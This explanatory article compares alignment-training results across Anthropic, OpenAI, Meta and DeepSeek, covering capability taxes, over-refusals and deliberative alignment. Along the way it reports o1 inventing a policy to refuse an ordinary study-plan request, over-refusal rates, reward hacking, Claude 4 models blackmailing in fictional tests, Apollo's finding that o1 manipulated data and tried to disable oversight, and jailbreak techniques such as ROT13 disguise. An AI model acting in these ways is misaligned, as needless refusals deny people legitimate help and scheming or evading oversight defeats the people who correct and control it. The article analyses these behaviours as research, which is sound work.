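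This reply seems right, but it supports only a narrow claim. A company that wanted to skip safety training would train its model to be helpful without the harmlessness data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, rather than release a raw base model. Anthropic's benchmark comparison is between plain language models and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it cannot isolate how the harmlessness data affected performance. The only sign of that effect comes from the crowdworkers, who preferred the assistants trained purely for helpfulness when judging only helpfulness. Anthropic's researchers expected caution to continue to reduce performance "on the margin".

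Without its pretraining mix, InstructGPT lost ability even on few-shot tests. Anthropic's large models lost none on average, although they had more to learn and no pretraining text to preserve their abilities during reinforcement learning. Even if Anthropic's bonus came only from drawing out existing skill, its results still differed from OpenAI's in showing no average tax on few-shot tests.

### How the design differed from InstructGPT's

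The two experiments used similar algorithms and differed in almost everything else.

| | Anthropic | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion | 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion |
| Largest reward model | 52 billion parameters | 6 billion parameters |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Context-distilled model | Model fine-tuned on contractors' written answers |
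| Separate harmlessness data | About 44,000 comparisons | None |
| Pretraining text during reinforcement learning | None | Eight passages per episode |
| Weight on the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 506,000, most of them written by a model | About 31,000, from customers |
| Capability tests | Mostly multiple choice | Several with free-form answers |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's bonus and OpenAI's tax. OpenAI's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, where the model has to write its own answer. Anthropic's only test of that kind was TriviaQA, which was also the only test on which its large models got worse. If Anthropic had used SQuADv2, DROP and French translation, it might have reported a tax too.

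HellaSwag is the only capability test in both papers, and their results on it conflict. After reinforcement learning without the pretraining mix, OpenAI's largest model lost about 4 points in the zero-shot version, while Anthropic's two largest models improved. The test format cannot easily explain this, because both companies presented the description with each possible ending and neither required the model to write anything.

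The different starting points may be part of the reason. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score by about 3 points zero-shot and 5 points few-shot, which accounts for most or all of the loss on this test. Anthropic skipped this stage. Its context distillation was closer to giving the model a permanent prompt, and half the text used for it came from the pretraining data. The comparison isn't exact, because the supervised model in OpenAI's results had gone through the contractors' answers 16 times, while the model that went on to reinforcement learning had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

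Supervised fine-tuning accounts for less of the drop on other benchmarks. On few-shot SQuADv2, it lowered the largest model's score by about 4 points, and the score after reinforcement learning was another 14 points lower.

The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's penalty was much weaker, so its models were freer to drift from their starting points, and one would expect them to have lost more capability.

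### Whether scale can explain the difference

Bai and colleagues thought the bonus came mainly from the size of their models. Other researchers had found that larger models learn new tasks from less data and forget less of what they knew, and Bai and colleagues regarded alignment as one more skill that a large model can learn alongside its others. Their results fit this view, since the same training hurt the small models and helped the large ones. They warned that people who studied alignment only in small models could draw the wrong conclusions.

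Scale may well be necessary for an alignment bonus, but InstructGPT shows that passing 10 billion parameters is not sufficient. OpenAI's largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the smaller of the two Anthropic models that showed a bonus, yet it had a substantial tax. It lost more performance on reading and translation than OpenAI's smaller models did.

The size of the reward model might matter as well. Anthropic found that larger preference models were harder to exploit, and that assistants trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on its largest preference model. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train an assistant 29 times as large. That could have made it easier for the assistant to learn habits that scored well but did harm elsewhere. However, Ouyang and colleagues reported that in early experiments, assistants trained with the 6-billion-parameter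 reward model were as strong as those trained with larger ones.

Settling the matter would require an experiment that applies both companies' methods to the same base model, changes one feature at a time and uses one set of tests. Neither paper includes one. Without it, any explanation is tentative, but the tests and the starting point seem more likely than scale to account for the difference.

### Anthropic's position by 2026

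The 2022 paper carried some weight as a statement of the company's views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised the project and led the work on its reinforcement learning systems, and Jared Kaplan, another founder, conceived and led the research. People who believe in a bonus still routinely cite the paper. For example, *The case for a negative alignment tax* quoted its discussion of large models at length in 2024.

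Anthropic's later documents describe safety training mainly as a way to improve conduct. As of November 2026, the company's alignment research page mentioned making Claude "helpful, harmless, and honest" and managing unexpected behaviour, but did not claim that this work raises capability. In a 2026 post on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Steen, Le and colleagues wrote that problems in the Claude 4 models, including blackmail in fictional scenarios, had shown that the safety training needed to improve.

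Anthropic has also accepted that some safeguards have drawbacks. In June 2026 it released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards to block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, separate classifiers check each prompt to Fable 5, and the system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic warned that these precautions could hinder performance when they shouldn't. The 2022 finding concerned the effect of training on the model itself, so this warning doesn't contradict it. But sending a customer's harmless biology question to a weaker model is still a form of alignment tax.

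It is unclear whether Anthropic has repeated its before-and-after test on a recent Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, compares the model's abilities with those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports results for the finished model unless it specifies otherwise. Comparing two different finished models does not isolate the effect of alignment training. Until Anthropic publishes scores for a recent model before and after that training, the claim of a bonus in general skills depends on the 2022 experiment, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters.

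Anthropic already has models that would allow a better test than the 2022 comparison with plain language models, which could not isolate the effect of harmlessness training. During the training of Opus 4.6, it evaluated several versions with broad safety training and several "helpful-only" versions, from which it had removed the harmlessness training, to find out how dangerous the model could be. For many of those tests, it reported the highest score that any version achieved. Some versions scored higher on tests of biological and chemical risks, and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic did not attribute these differences to safety training, and they could have other causes, such as refusals or the stage of training at which it saved each version. If it ran the same general tests on a helpful-only version and an otherwise identical version with safety training, the results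 would show how harmlessness training affects a model's skills.

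## Capability tests before and after alignment training at other developers

OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since published further comparisons of models with and without alignment or safety training, covering GPT-4 (2023), Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). None of the three reported a general bonus like the one in Anthropic's 2022 paper. Average scores mostly stayed level, but they can hide the losses that did occur, such as less reliable confidence or more refusals of factual questions. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the comparisons still show which kinds of test can detect an alignment tax.

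### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The exams include the LSAT for admission to US law schools, Advanced Placement (AP) exams for secondary school students and three tests for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had not changed it much.

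GPT-4's training, unlike InstructGPT's, included refusals. OpenAI added safety prompts and used GPT-4 to classify the responses under a written rubric as proper refusals, evasive refusals, harmful answers or safe, helpful answers. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The exam comparison therefore covers helpfulness and safety training together, so a small bonus from one could cancel out a small tax from the other.

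Individual exam scores changed much more than the average did. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the average size of a change was 5.5 points. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The changes follow no obvious pattern. Physics scores rose and calculus scores fell, and scores moved in opposite directions on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which belong to the same series of math contests.

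Chance probably explains much of this, because the exams are short. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so GPT-4's rise from 20% to 32% came from three more correct answers. The 28 changes have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, which gives a rough standard error for their average:

standard error = 6.8 ÷ √28 ≈ 1.3 points

The measured gain of 0.3 points is well within the margin of error. A true loss or gain of 2 points would also fit the results, so these exams can rule out losses as large as InstructGPT's on reading tests, but not a small effect.

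OpenAI also gave both models worked examples with explanations. Anthropic had found a capability gain from alignment training only in zero-shot tests, which include no examples, so the exam comparison was unlikely to show a similar gain in GPT-4.

Results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, are weak evidence of a negative alignment tax. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. But truthfulness was one of OpenAI's training goals, so the gain is in behavior as much as in capability. OpenAI also did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

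The comparison omits tests in which the model writes its own answer, where InstructGPT had some of its largest losses. OpenAI left out the exams' essays and other written questions because its way of testing them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. It published few-shot scores of 80.9 on DROP and 95.3% on HellaSwag for the base model only. InstructGPT had shown a tax on both tests, but without matching scores after RLHF, these figures can't show whether the tax had gone.

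### GPT-4's loss of calibration

RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, which exam scores do not measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by grouping GPT-4's answers by the probability the model had assigned to them and calculating what share of each group was correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training (the alignment training that follows pretraining).

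A toy example shows why this matters even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and gets 45 of those right, and it is 50% confident in the other 50 and gets 25 right. Someone who checks only the 50 doubtful answers will catch 25 of the 30 mistakes. After RLHF, the model still gets 70 right but is 95% confident in all 100 answers, so the user can no longer use its confidence to choose which ones to check.

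This is an alignment tax, though comparing accuracy scores would not reveal it. It probably arises because pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to what comes next, while RLHF rewards it for answers that people prefer. Anthropic had seen a related decline in 2022, when its code models became worse at predicting text after RLHF. Many users would not notice the change directly, since OpenAI measured the model's internal probabilities and not how sure its answers sounded.

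### Adding safety data to Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta came closer than Anthropic had to isolating the effect of harmlessness data. It fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model six times, each time on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Two of Meta's own reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each scored the models' answers to a different set of prompts.

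With more safety data, the models handled risky prompts much better, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which Meta suggested was because the models already had enough helpfulness data. Even the mixture with all the safety data had nine helpfulness examples for every safety example, so a developer with less helpfulness data might get a different result.

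Meta got a similar result when it compared two versions of its chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, only one of which was trained on adversarial prompts during RLHF. That version scored higher on safety, and the distribution of helpfulness scores was about the same for both.

However, over-refusals (which Meta calls false refusals) increased as Meta added safety data. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. The rate was much higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Meta's researchers also noticed that the models with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously.

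Refusals of ordinary prompts would hardly have affected the average helpfulness score. If a normal answer scores 0.80 and a needless refusal scores 0, refusing one prompt in 2,000 lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.7996. Results on the borderline prompts would better show how much needless refusals affect someone who mostly asks about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse with questions about overdoses.

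Meta's experiment is good evidence that a developer can add safety data without making a chatbot less helpful on ordinary requests. It is much weaker evidence about mathematics or programming, because a reward model can miss errors that people would also miss. Meta did not find a negative alignment tax, since helpfulness did not rise with the amount of safety data.

The loss in capability may have been small partly because Meta limited where it used context distillation, which here involved a prompt telling the model to be safe and responsible. Using it on harmless requests could make answers worse and cause more over-refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. It still made some good answers vague, so Meta kept a new answer only when its safety reward model scored it above the old one.

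Meta also chose not to filter its pretraining data aggressively, partly because a model that has seen unpleasant text may be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech. If heavy filtering reduces a model's abilities, a comparison that starts from the finished base model won't measure that part of the alignment tax.

### Model size and refusals in Llama 3

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that the balance between safety and over-refusal depended on model size. Meta tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and measured how often each model broke its safety policy and how often it refused harmless borderline prompts, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from a friend. Models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about as safe. The larger models were better at telling harmful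 requests from ones that only sounded harmful, so they achieved a better combination of the two rates. Meta used different mixtures for different sizes.

This fits Anthropic's finding that alignment training hurt small models more, although Anthropic tested general skills and Meta tested refusals. Meta said it also monitored helpfulness benchmarks to make sure safety training did not lower the scores. But the charts in its discussion of safety training show violations and over-refusals, which are evidence about refusal behavior and can't settle whether the training affected capabilities.

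Llama 3's safety involved a trade-off even on those two measures. In Meta's multilingual tests, the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, broke the safety policy significantly less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. Meta did not name the competitor and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the tests were internal.

Meta also found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so it had to collect safety data for each language, which added to the cost of development.

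### DeepSeek-R1's refusals of factual questions

DeepSeek reported an alignment tax on a test of factual knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model but without R1's training in long reasoning. R1 beat V3 on almost every test, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, where it scored 30.1% to V3's 24.9%. But on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7% to V3's 68.0%. According to the first version of the paper, this was mainly because R1 tended to refuse some questions after reinforcement learning for safety, and R1 could score over 70% without that training.

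On DeepSeek's figures, the tax is more than 6 points. The gap of 4.3 points between R1 and V3 understates it, because R1's other training had made it better at factual questions. One can also estimate how many questions R1 refused. If it would otherwise have got 70% right, and the questions it refused were no harder than the rest, then:

share refused = 1 − 63.7 ÷ 70 ≈ 9%

R1 presumably still contained the information needed to answer many of these questions. Anthropic's alignment bonus probably came from making existing knowledge easier to use, and DeepSeek's alignment tax seems to have come from making it harder to use. In both cases the score changed more than the knowledge did. But a refusal still leaves the user without an answer, even if the model could have given one.

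The evidence for the 70% figure is thin, since DeepSeek gave no exact score for a version of R1 without safety training. A later version of the paper keeps R1's score, but its discussion of the results omits the explanation. It adds a score of 66.4% for R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and was trained only to give correct answers in the right format, with no safety training. That score is above R1's but below the 70% that DeepSeek thought R1 could reach.

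DeepSeek also measured a small tax from making the model's reasoning easier to read. Its models tended to mix Chinese and English while working through a problem, so it added this reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward equal to the proportion of words in the right language. With the reward, the model used one language consistently and did about as well at mathematics, but slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison is close to a matched one, since the two runs differed only in the reward, but it concerns readability, not harm.

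Training a model against DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model also hurt its results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, even as the reward kept rising. Exploiting flaws in a reward this way is called reward hacking. In response, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

R1's coding did not get worse in that final stage, when DeepSeek also applied its safety reward. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 33.2% to 34.4% on hard problems and from 81.4% to 83.5% on medium ones. This gain should not be credited to alignment training, because the same stage included more practice on mathematics and code, with rewards for correct answers, which could easily explain it.

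DeepSeek also tested a filter outside the model that flags conversations when users' messages contain certain keywords and sends them to DeepSeek-V3 for review. On 1,120 questions about risky subjects, the filter cut R1's unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek regarded the extra refusals as a drawback because it preferred a safe answer with a warning to no answer. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for Llama 3, likewise reduced violations and increased refusals, a kind of tax that tests of the model alone would not measure.

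### When a developer publishes no comparison

If a developer publishes scores only for its finished model, readers can't tell whether alignment training raised or lowered them. It would be reasonable to infer a hidden tax only if developers usually ran the test and published just the flattering results. Developers do sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss of calibration and DeepSeek did with R1's loss on Chinese SimpleQA.

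A developer may also lack a suitable "before" model to test. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct reasoning, helpfulness and safety in the same final stage, so no saved version of R1 differs from the finished one only in its safety training. To get one, DeepSeek would have to repeat the stage without the safety reward. Base models are also hard to test fairly, as OpenAI found with the written exam questions.

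Developers can have other reasons for keeping training details secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety, but still published its comparison of exam scores before and after alignment training.

Even if developers are somewhat less likely to publish a comparison that shows a tax, a missing comparison is only weak evidence of one. Suppose 90% of developers with a tax and 80% of those with a bonus publish no comparison. Someone who initially thinks a tax and a bonus are equally likely should, on finding no comparison, put the chance of a tax at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a missing comparison is not usable evidence of either a tax or a bonus.

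The comparisons that OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek did publish are as follows.

| Developer and report | Year | Comparison | Result | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | 2023 | Base model and RLHF model on 28 multiple-choice exams | 73.7% before, 74.0% after | Capability: no clear change |
| OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | 2023 | Calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training | Significantly worse after | Capability: tax |
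| Meta, *Llama 2* | 2023 | Six amounts of safety data with helpfulness data fixed | Safer answers, level helpfulness scores, more over-refusals | Refusal: trade-off |
| Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | Different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data at two model sizes | Better balance in larger models | Refusal: depends on size |
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | R1 with safety training and DeepSeek's estimate without it, on Chinese SimpleQA | 63.7% with, over 70% without | Capability: tax through refusals |
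| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | A 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward | Similar mathematics, slightly worse coding | Capability: small tax |

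## OpenAI's deliberative alignment and the Pareto claim

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method used to train its o1 reasoning models, and reported that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless ones (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024). The claim is about refusals, not skills, and does not extend to prompts with images. OpenAI's published scores support it for text, although the gain on harmless requests is very small.

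### How a model learns to reason about written rules

Guan and colleagues blamed many safety failures on earlier training that made models answer at once, however difficult the request, and work out a developer's rules from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment gives the model time to think and teaches it the text of the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI then takes prompts sorted into safety categories and puts the rules for the relevant category in front of each one.

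OpenAI uses "Translate the following sentence into Spanish: How do I build a bomb?" as an example of a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject. If this prompt were in the training set under illicit behaviour, the model might be shown rules that ban instructions for making weapons but allow translation of the user's own text. In one attempt, it might reason that the sentence contains no instructions, and translate it. In another, it might refuse just because the sentence contains the word "bomb".

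A judge model that can also see the rules scores these attempts, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. Here the judge should reject the refusal. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the helpful-only model on what remains:

when generating the data: request + rules → reasoning + answer

when training on it: request → reasoning + answer

This is context distillation, which Anthropic and Meta had also used. OpenAI's version adds training on reasoning that cites the rules, so the model learns to recall the rule about translation without seeing it.

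Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives requests without the rules, and a judge that has the rules scores its answers. The judge would give a correct translation a high reward and a needless refusal a low one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects for good reasoning only during fine-tuning and avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for admirable reasoning could learn to write it for show. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, compares this danger to a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on their homework and so received accounts of research that nobody had done.

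People write none of the reasoning or answers, which saves much of the human labour that InstructGPT had needed. Guan and colleagues argued that fewer people would be qualified for such work as models improved. But the finished model has to use computing power to reason whenever it answers. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better on safety when it reasoned for longer, so some of the improvement requires extra computing on every request.

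### o1's scores on harmful and harmless requests

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on how often they refused harmless requests and how easily they could be tricked into answering harmful ones. It described the result both as a Pareto improvement and as an advance of the "Pareto frontier". The second description is weaker, because a model advances the frontier if no existing model does at least as well on both measures. A rival could still refuse fewer harmless requests than o1 if it was easier to trick.

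The comparison with GPT-4o is easier to check because OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives the scores below. The perfect score on each test is 1. The early version, o1-preview, could not take images.

| Test | Desired behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Resist known jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resist | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
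| OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests | Avoid unsafe answers | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| XSTest | Answer harmless requests | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's standard set of harmless requests | Answer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests with images | Avoid unsafe answers | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| Harmless requests with images | Answer | 0.48 | – | 0.96 |

The gain on StrongREJECT is very large, partly because of how OpenAI scored it. For each harmful request, OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques, which are ways of writing a prompt to get around a model's safety training. A model that resists 27 of 30 techniques but fails against the other three therefore scores 0 for that request. GPT-4o's score of 0.22 does not mean that it complied with 78% of harmful requests. On jailbreaks that OpenAI had found in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.97 and o1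 scored 0.99.

The gain on XSTest is much less certain. The test has 250 harmless prompts, of which GPT-4o answered 231 and o1 answered 235. If one treats the two sets of results as independent samples, then:

standard error of the difference = √(0.924 × 0.076 ÷ 250 + 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.023

The measured gain of 0.016 is smaller than that. It also depends on one category of 25 questions about the private details of fictional characters, where GPT-4o answered 11 and o1 answered 17. On the other 225 prompts, o1 answered two fewer than GPT-4o. A safer conclusion is that o1 was about as willing as GPT-4o to answer harmless requests. That is still enough for a Pareto improvement on these two tests, since only one of the scores has to rise.

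The evidence is stronger for o1-preview, which answered 244 of the 250 prompts, a gain of more than two standard errors over GPT-4o, and had the best StrongREJECT score of the three. The later o1 scored lower on both tests, even though it beat o1-preview on a broad exam of academic knowledge in English and all 14 other languages OpenAI tried. Greater general ability evidently did not guarantee better judgement about refusals. However, OpenAI warned that scores could change as the model was updated, so its chart and its system card may describe slightly different versions of o1.

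When requests included images, o1 refused only 4% of the harmless ones, compared with about half for GPT-4o. But it gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful ones, up from about 1% for GPT-4o. Many developers would accept this trade-off, though it isn't a Pareto improvement.

### Safety results outside the two axes

The same system card includes safety tests on which o1 did worse than GPT-4o. In a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, about 6% of the attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, against 3.5% for GPT-4o. For harmful responses to combined text and images, the rates were 5% and 4%. For malicious code, o1 did slightly better, at 5% to GPT-4o's 6%. OpenAI found that once an attacker got past o1's refusals, o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers, which were more often severe enough to count as violations.

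Expert testers hired by OpenAI noticed the same thing. In conversations where they considered at least one model's answer unsafe, they rated o1 safer 60% of the time and GPT-4o safer 28%. When they rated GPT-4o safer, it was often because o1 had given more detail in reply to a request for dangerous advice. Refusal rates don't measure how much more harm a more capable model can do with each mistake.

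Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, tested o1 and GPT-4o for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developers or users. It told each model to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In these tests o1 secretly manipulated data 19% of the time and tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time, while GPT-4o did neither. Because Apollo designed the scenarios to make scheming the best strategy, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, o1's improvement over GPT-4o did not extend to every measure of safety.

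Mowshowitz objected that the results cover only "mundane safety", by which he meant whether o1 follows OpenAI's content policy. He thought the method would work well for a model that already had good aims and made mistakes in applying the rules. He expected more careful reasoning to make things worse if the model had bad aims. Guan and colleagues did not claim to have solved that problem, and wrote that their encouraging results might not last because more capable models could develop goals of their own.

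Reasoning about rules can also produce a new kind of needless refusal, in which the model applies a rule that does not exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university in China. o1 reasoned that admissions offices warn applicants against using AI, decided that helping would be a form of "academic doping", and refused. OpenAI used another model to search about 100,000 responses for signs of deception and found 91 cases, or about one in 1,100, where o1 had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. The search was rough, but XSTest would probably miss such refusals because its prompts are harmless ones that sound dangerous.

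### Better reasoning as a cause of better safety

In its announcement of deliberative alignment, OpenAI called the method an example of how "improvements in capabilities can be leveraged to improve safety". This is the reverse of an alignment bonus, in which safety work improves capabilities.

The order of the training fits that description, because o1 could already reason when the safety training began. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), first posted a few weeks before OpenAI's paper, notes that deliberative alignment assumes a model that already reasons. It reports that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also make ordinary models reason their way to safer answers.

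OpenAI illustrated the benefit with a request from the operator of a pornographic website for a payment method that the police could not trace. The user had disguised the request in ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, noticed the trick, considered the rule against helping people evade the police, and refused. Its ability to decode the message let it apply the rule, but also created the risk, because a model that couldn't read the code couldn't have helped the user.

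Guan and colleagues came closest to claiming a negative alignment tax when they said they believed a more precise line between answering and refusing could lead to models that were "not just safer but also more helpful". They were describing future models, not reporting a measured result. A model that stops refusing harmless questions is more useful to the people who ask them, but that would not make it better at the questions it already answered.

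### Skill scores with and without safety training

The announcement reports only safety benchmarks. OpenAI's system card comes closer to testing skills, because it compares the released models with "pre-mitigation" versions that lacked the additional safety training. The comparison was meant to show how dangerous the models could be, so most of the tests concern biology, hacking, persuasion and autonomous work.

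Scores with and without the safety training differed little. On 108 questions about fixing errors in laboratory procedures, o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points with the training and by 6 without it. On 75 data science competitions, with ten attempts at each, o1 won at least a bronze medal in about 24% with the training and 27% without it. Each gap amounts to about two questions or competitions. Both versions of o1 scored 33–34% on another test of laboratory procedures, and both versions of o1-preview solved 41.3% of a set of real software problems. These results show no sign of a large tax or bonus.

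However, they are not a matched comparison. OpenAI stated that the pre-mitigation models went through different post-training procedures, and some results suggest that the differences were substantial. Asked to find the published genome of the Ebola virus in an online archive, o1-preview succeeded in all ten attempts, while its pre-mitigation version never did. Safety training is very unlikely to have taught the model to search an archive. According to OpenAI's web edition of the card, OpenAI also ran these tests on a near-final version of o1 and the refusal tests on the released one, so the skill scores and the refusal scores do not describe exactly the same model.

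Where the card does show a tax, refusals caused it. OpenAI left the released o1 out of a test of political persuasion because the model refused to take part, a refusal which the training was meant to produce. The tax on o1-preview looks less deliberate. That model often refused to write a program that imitated OpenAI's API, which lowered its scores on some software tasks.

### Whether the method deserves the credit

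GPT-4o is a poor control for o1 because it answers without a long chain of thought, and the two models differ in much of their training besides the safety method. A reasoning model might tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately even with older safety training. o1's safety training also included OpenAI's earlier refusal training.

OpenAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Guan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined how it reasoned about safety. This is evidence that both stages matter, but it does not show how much of o1's lead over GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini came from deliberative alignment and how much from its general ability to reason.

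Comparing the models with their pre-mitigation versions, which lacked the additional safety training, gives another partial test of the Pareto claim. In one category of sexual content, o1-preview avoided unsafe answers 57% of the time without the training and 97% of the time with it. The same comparison is uninformative for o1, because its pre-mitigation version already scored at least 96% in every category. OpenAI's XSTest results cover only the released models, so we can't tell whether the training that reduced unsafe answers also changed the number of needless refusals. A matched test would need both measures for each model, with and without the training.

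Mowshowitz raised a different doubt about the StrongREJECT scores. He argued that people had developed the jailbreaks then in use against models that did not reason about rules, and that attackers could be expected to find new ones aimed at the chain of thought. He added that OpenAI was well aware of this. OpenAI reported that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, which is some reassurance, but such scenarios are an easier test than an attacker who has studied the method.

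### The resemblance to Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already trained models on written principles with a method called Constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and then an AI, instead of human contractors, judges which of two answers follows them better. Astral Codex Ten described OpenAI's method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" and considered it a straightforward extension of existing technology that gets good results.

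According to OpenAI's announcement, Constitutional AI uses principles to help produce the training labels, and the model learns from the labels alone. Deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that contains the rules, which it can then recall and apply when it answers. For the bomb sentence, Constitutional AI would teach a model that translating is the better response, while deliberative alignment would also teach it the rule that makes translating acceptable.

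The distinction is a plausible reason why o1 might handle unfamiliar requests better. But the approach isn't exclusive to OpenAI, since both companies use a model's own understanding of written rules to train it, and any developer with a reasoning model could add the remaining step. OpenAI later built on the same two training stages for safe-completion, which rewards the most helpful answer the rules allow.

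Both methods also share a weakness, because the training signal comes from the judgement of a model much like the one being trained. Alexander thought this less circular than it looks, because a model that can pass university mathematics tests can understand a list of rules, and the training only has to make it follow them. Mowshowitz was more worried that any mistake in the starting model or the rules would become entrenched. OpenAI compares the results with human evaluations afterwards, but Mowshowitz expected this to catch only the kinds of problem that other methods already caught.

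### Deliberative alignment in smaller models

The first stage of the method is simple enough for outsiders to try with open models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) of the University of Maryland did so in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven reasoning models (1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters) as teachers and six ordinary models (0.5 billion to 14 billion) as students. Each teacher was given the safety rules and wrote reasoning and answers. A separate safety model filtered these, and each student trained on what was left. In OpenAI's procedure, by contrast, a reasoning model learned from its own reasoning.

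Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but they did not reliably produce safer students. The choice of teacher had a clearer effect on skills, with students losing more ability when they learned from small teachers. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this with school mathematics problems and part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, lost 48–57% of its performance after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

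That is a far larger alignment tax than any developer has reported for a finished product, but safety is probably not the main reason for it. A student model that learns to imitate the reasoning of a model one-ninth its size would probably get worse at mathematics whatever the reasoning was about. Developers who train on safety reasoning from a much smaller model risk a similar loss, but the result is weak evidence about o1.

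The study's safety findings are more relevant to OpenAI's method. Pathmanathan and Huang had the trained students answer each harmful request eight times. For many requests that a student had failed on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The students had learned to reason about safety but did not do so consistently.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with its original version, before the safety training:

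average divergence = (1 ÷ L) × Σ KL(trained student ‖ original student)

The sum adds the KL divergence at each of the L tokens (words or parts of words) in the request and the answer. Unsafe answers had a lower average divergence, which means the trained student was behaving much as it had before training. This earlier behavior persisted despite the new reasoning, even after reinforcement learning.

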